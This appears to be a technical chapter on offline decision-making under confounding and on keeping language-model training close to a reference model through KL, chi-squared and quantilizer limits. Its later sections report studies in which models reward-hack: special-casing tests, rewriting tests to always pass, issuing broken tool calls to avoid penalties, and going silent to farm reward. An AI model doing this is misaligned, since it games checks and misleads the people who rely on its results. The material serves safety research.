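An instrument is a recorded factor that changes the action but affects the outcome only through that action. The strict and lenient judges in the bail example serve as an instrument. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise during holidays, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. A change in the price of fuel affects ticket prices without changing how many people want to travel, so the learner can use it to estimate the real effect of ticket prices on sales.

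In the hospital, the instrument could be the duty roster. Suppose chance determines whether a patient arrives during an eager or a reluctant doctor's shift:

| Shift | Mild cases treated | Severe cases treated | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 20% | 100% | 0.755 |
| Reluctant | 0% | 80% | 0.730 |

The eager doctors treat 20 percentage points more of their patients, and survival among their patients is 2.5 points higher. Dividing the survival difference by the treatment difference gives an effect of $0.025/0.20=0.125$ without using severity. This is the true difference in survival between treating everyone and treating no one.

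Dividing by 0.20 makes the estimate less precise because it multiplies the sampling error by five. With 10,000 patients on each kind of shift, the 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 19 percentage points. A pessimistic learner would use the lower end, which is still positive. If the two kinds of doctor differed by only 2 percentage points in how often they treated, the interval would be about ten times as wide and would include large harms.

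In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022) combine instruments with pessimism for sequences of decisions. They replace the usual importance weight with one that includes the instrument, find the set of value functions that fit the resulting equations, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. With $N$ patients and $T$ decisions each, the chosen policy's shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithmic factors. One version of the method needs coverage only for the best policy. Another needs coverage for every policy but assumes less about the model of values. A third combines the two and works if either set of conditions holds.

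We can check in the log whether the instrument affects treatment. As with the judges, we need outside knowledge to establish that the two kinds of shift have similar patients and otherwise similar care. Fu and colleagues also require that the hidden cause not alter how strongly the instrument affects treatment. This holds in the table, where the eager doctors' treatment rate is 20 points higher for both mild and severe cases. The same division would give an effect of 20 points if their extra treatments went only to severe cases, and 5 points if they went only to mild cases.

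For long sequences, Fu and colleagues also require the hidden cause to be "memoryless", meaning that, given the current recorded state, it doesn't depend on earlier hidden causes or actions. A doctor's passing impression might meet this condition, but an unrecorded chronic disease would not. Shao uses methods based on instruments, but acknowledges that real datasets may not meet the strong assumptions these methods need.

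### Combining logs from several places

One hospital's log may have a good instrument but no useful proxies, while another's has the reverse. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines such sources to learn a policy for a place that may differ from all of them.

Removing confounding within one hospital does not ensure that a guarantee holds at another. Suppose treatment has the same effects everywhere, but 70 percent of patients at the new hospital are severe cases, compared with half at the old one. Treating everyone would then give a survival rate of 0.705 at the new hospital, down from 0.775 at the old one, so a lower bound of 0.75 that was valid at the old hospital would be false at the new one.

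Liao and colleagues start with a diagram showing which causal relationships are the same in every place and which may differ. They use it to work out which source can supply each missing quantity, then estimate these quantities with instruments and proxies. They then apply pessimism, choosing the policy with the best worst-case value over everything that fits the combined data. For single decisions with simple linear models, the shortfall again shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. For sequences of decisions, they rely on further assumptions, including normally distributed random changes from one state to the next.

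The numerical experiments support the method, but its guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. If the diagram shows a drug's effect as the same in two hospitals when the effect differs, the combined estimate can be wrong.

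## Staying close to a reference model in language-model training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. When a model writes the responses in a training log, developers can therefore calculate each response's propensity, the probability that the model would choose it, rather than estimate it. If the log includes the whole prompt, no unrecorded cause influenced the choice. Poor coverage and reward errors remain problems, and developers try to limit both by keeping the trained model close to the one that wrote the data.

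### From comparisons to a trained model

In this setting the prompt $x$ is the state and the response $a$ is the action. Training starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually learned to imitate good responses. The reference writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. The standard Bradley-Terry model of these choices gives each response a reward $r$ and assumes that

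$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}$$

so a response with one more point of reward wins 73 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons and then trains a policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat r(x,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}\right]$$

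The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy:

$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,a)/\beta}$$

Training therefore reweights the reference model's responses by their reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior.

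Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It solves the last formula for the reward, puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model, and chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{(x,a_+,a_-)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_-\mid x)}\right)$$

where $a_+$ is the preferred response, $a_-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. The comparisons are fixed before training begins, so DPO is offline learning with one decision per prompt. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, analyze it this way.

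Coverage matters because the formula depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose the log compares responses A and B but never includes C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 percent fits the log exactly as well as one that gives them 3, 1 and 96 percent, because both favor A over B by three to one. The second policy almost always chooses C, even though the log contains no evidence about it.

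### What three closeness rules allow

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response to some prompt with probability $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and a faulty reward ranks that response above all others. How often the trained model can give that response depends on how the developer measures closeness to the reference model.

One rule is to sample at random from the top 1 percent of the reference's responses, ranked by reward. Jessica Taylor named systems of this kind quantilizers, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. No response can become more than 100 times as likely as before, so

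$$P(\text{harm})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{0.01}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The same argument limits any expected cost to 100 times the reference's, even if the designer never thought of that cost.

Another rule sets a budget for the KL divergence. The cheapest way to raise the probability of harm to $p$ is to scale up the harmful response and scale down everything else evenly, which costs

$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

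This is 6.2 nats for $p=\tfrac12$ and 13.8 nats for $p=1$.

A third rule limits the chi-squared divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2]$. The same change now costs $(p-\varepsilon)^2/(\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon))$, so with a budget of 100,

$$p\le\varepsilon+\sqrt{100\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\approx0.01$$

(Huang and colleagues define the divergence with a factor of one half, which makes this a budget of 50.)

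All three caps depend on how often the reference does harm:

| Rule | Reference harms 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Chi-squared budget of 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| KL budget of 6.2 nats | 50% | 74% | 100% |
| KL budget of 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The KL rule would look weak even with tighter budgets. Sampling from the top 1 percent of responses uses at most 4.6 nats of KL divergence and 99 units of chi-squared divergence. A KL budget of 4.6 nats would still allow harm 38 percent of the time. KL averages the logarithm of the change in probability, so a response made 500,000 times as likely adds only about twice as much to the divergence per use as one made 1,000 times as likely.

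None of these rules offers any protection if the reference does harm one time in a hundred. *When to use quantilization* states the underlying assumption that any failures the teacher leaves out of the reward are not mistakes the teacher often makes. The delivery drivers violate this assumption because they usually broke the speed limit and their reward counted only travel time.

The caps apply equally to good responses. Under the top 1 percent rule, an excellent answer that the reference model produces one time in a million can appear at most one time in 10,000.

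The protection also depends on whether the rule applies to a whole output or to each step of it. Suppose a harmful plan takes three choices, each of which the reference makes with probability 1 percent, so that the whole plan has a probability of one in a million. Sampling from the top 1 percent of whole plans raises that to at most one in 10,000, but sampling from the top 1 percent at every choice can make the plan certain. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A limit on average divergence across prompts has a similar weakness, because a model can diverge from the reference by 13.8 nats on one prompt in a thousand while its average stays near 0.014.

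A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, since if each response has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of being harmful, the chance that any of the 100 is harmful is at most $100\varepsilon$. This multiplies the computation needed for every answer. A discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

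### Errors where the reference rarely goes

The chi-squared divergence also measures how far one can trust a reward model away from its training data. Let $C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, which equals one plus the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big|\hat r-r\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(\hat r-r)^2\big]}$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the mean squared error on the reference's responses is 0.0001. If $C^\pi$ is 100, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.1. A policy that gives the one-in-a-million response half the time has a $C^\pi$ of about 250,000, so its bound is 5, which is useless when rewards only range from 0 to 1. The reward model could overrate that response by a full point, which would add only 0.000001 to the mean squared error.

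Huang and colleagues build this idea into DPO by replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They call the result χPO. In the running example, if the harmful response scores one point more than all the others and $\beta=0.05$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the harmful response 99.8 percent of the time. The ideal χPO policy gives it about 18 times in a million.

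They prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, χPO falls short of any comparator policy $\pi^*$ by at most a constant times

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $R_{\max}$ the range of true rewards and $V_{\max}$ the range of rewards that the policies imply. This is single-policy concentrability for preference data, whereas DPO's guarantee needs good coverage of every candidate.

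The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ can greatly weaken the guarantee. It is about 7 when rewards span one point and 22,000 when they span five, because it is hard to estimate the size of a difference from comparisons that almost always go the same way. The best $\beta$ also depends on the comparator's coverage, which is unknown. The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow a single reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no comparable guarantee is possible for general preferences, such as those of a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

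#### Extreme errors

Even a tiny KL budget can fail. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards that are the sum of true usefulness and an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence.

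For example, suppose a response from the reference model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and all the extreme scores are due to error. A policy that scores above 1,000 on 1 percent of prompts gains at least about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.08 nats. A policy that scores above a million on one prompt in 100,000 gains as much, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. Neither is noticeably more useful than the reference. The chi-squared divergence is about 100 in both cases, so a tight limit on it would rule out both policies, although even this limit can fail when the tails are heavier.

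If the error is instead light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can make the best policy as useful as one likes. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best of these 1 percent of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. But they expect real errors to be related to usefulness, in which case light tails alone don't guarantee a useful policy. A bounded reward prevents the extreme case.

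### When the reference is an imitation

The people whose behavior a reference model imitates may be trustworthy even if the model isn't. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Suppose the people never do a certain harm, while the imitator does it one time in a million. The imitation is excellent, since the divergence from the people to the imitator is only about 0.000001 nats. But a policy allowed to diverge from the imitator by 13.8 nats can do the harm every time, and its divergence from the people is then infinite.

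Cohen and colleagues prove that more data barely helps with this problem when the imitator is an idealized Bayesian, which considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter ones more weight. Any hypothesis about how people behave can be altered by adding an exception that says to maximize the reward once some event $E$ has happened. If $E$ has never happened, both versions have predicted the data equally well, so no amount of data favors the original. If the exception takes 20 bits to write down, the altered version keeps at least $2^{-20}$ of the original's weight, or about one millionth. After $E$, a budget of 13.9 nats is therefore enough to switch permanently to maximizing the reward.

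Realistic exceptions would take more than 20 bits. But their length depends on the data only through the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and that complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The experiment used Mixtral, an open model that was nearly state of the art at the time, as both the reference model and a simulated student. The trained model played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, silence was the likely continuation under the reference model, so further silences added almost none. With a limit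 of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 20-nat model 89 percent of the time and to those of the 10-nat model 85 percent of the time.

A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make any behavior certain if its probability under the imitator is at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the imitator probably made this behavior too likely. Longer conversations did not reduce the problem, so Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

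Cohen and colleagues propose making the *imitator* pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models put the chance of some harm at 0, 1 and 10 in a million, the imitator uses 0, and no policy within a finite KL budget of the imitator can cause the harm. With high probability the set includes the true model, in which case any policy within budget of the imitator is also within budget of the people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. The proof covers only an idealized version that nobody can compute, and they did not test an approximation.

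### Filtered fine-tuning data

Developers often try to improve a reference by filtering bad responses out of its training data. In 2025, *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reported that a model can learn a bad habit from data in which every final answer is good. The habit was reward hacking, here meaning code that treats a test case as a special exception so that it passes. The experiment had three steps:

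1. GPT-4o-mini solved coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt encouraged it to pass the tests even if this took special-casing, and 28 percent of its solutions were hacks.
2. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining hacks. They inspected the data by hand and ended up with 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the same model on these examples with the encouraging prompt removed, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

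The model hacked significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, hacking decreased.

The filter creates selection bias in the statistical sense, because the data contain no hacks under a prompt that actually produces them 28 percent of the time. But that bias should make an imitator hack less, as it did when the prompt was kept in the training data. Hacking increased because the prompt was removed. Half of the reasoning in the filtered examples mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Without the prompt, the model learned to reason this way about ordinary problems. The closest hospital parallel is a log that omits what the doctors were responding to, except that here the omission distorts the model's habits rather than an estimated outcome.

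Subliminal learning could explain part of the effect. In this phenomenon, a model told to love cats writes number sequences, and a model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to love cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes this to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights. If subliminal learning were the only cause, the filtered examples should have had little effect on other models, but GPT-4o hacked more after training on them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less, but still more than when the encouraging prompt stayed in. The experiment did not include training on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the mechanism more cleanly.

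A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, reverses the swap. It generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on them as if they were responses to prompts that permit it. This reduced special-casing, sycophancy and tampering with evaluation code, which supports the explanation that the mismatch between prompts causes the effect.

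#### A filter that checks the wrong thing

A more ordinary failure occurs when the filter cannot recognize the bad behavior. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 arithmetic puzzles by editing one file while another file tested the answer. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed, but about 1.2 percent of these were hacks, such as changing the test so that it always passed.

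They fine-tuned several open models on this data and then trained them further by reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the test. Two of eight models learned to hack without the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, models that had not hacked before began hacking within 100 training steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, hacked on 96 percent of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero. In datasets of 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks from 5 percent to 10 or 20 percent made smaller models start hacking sooner.

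Selection bias is a minor part of this. The filter removed only about 400 solutions, so it could hardly change the share of hacks, and it left in a behavior that the later reward favored. Because the reference already hacks 1.2 percent of the time, the top 1 percent rule would let the trained model hack every time. Going from 1.2 to 96 percent takes a KL divergence from the reference of only about 4 nats.

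### Logs from deployed models

Production logs can have classical selection bias. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains its coding model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

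Dropping broken calls from the data gave the model an incentive to make them. If success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model would fail 80 percent of the time, an honest attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call brings no penalty. Including broken calls as negative examples fixed the problem. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. A fixed log would not have let them watch the behavior change.

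Voluntary ratings are also a selective sample of users' opinions. If 70 percent of responses are good, but 2 percent of satisfied users and 10 percent of dissatisfied users leave a rating, only 32 percent of the ratings are positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) notes that the same feedback can result from many combinations of response quality and rating habits. Its correction adds prior information about how often users leave ratings. On a public dataset with simulated selection, the corrected estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality.

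*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies logs of users editing a model's responses. Each edited response can be paired with the original and treated as the preferred one. The χPO guarantee does not directly apply, because it assumes that the reference model wrote both responses, and a user may write something that the reference model almost never would. The people who later use the model may also have different preferences from the users who made the edits.
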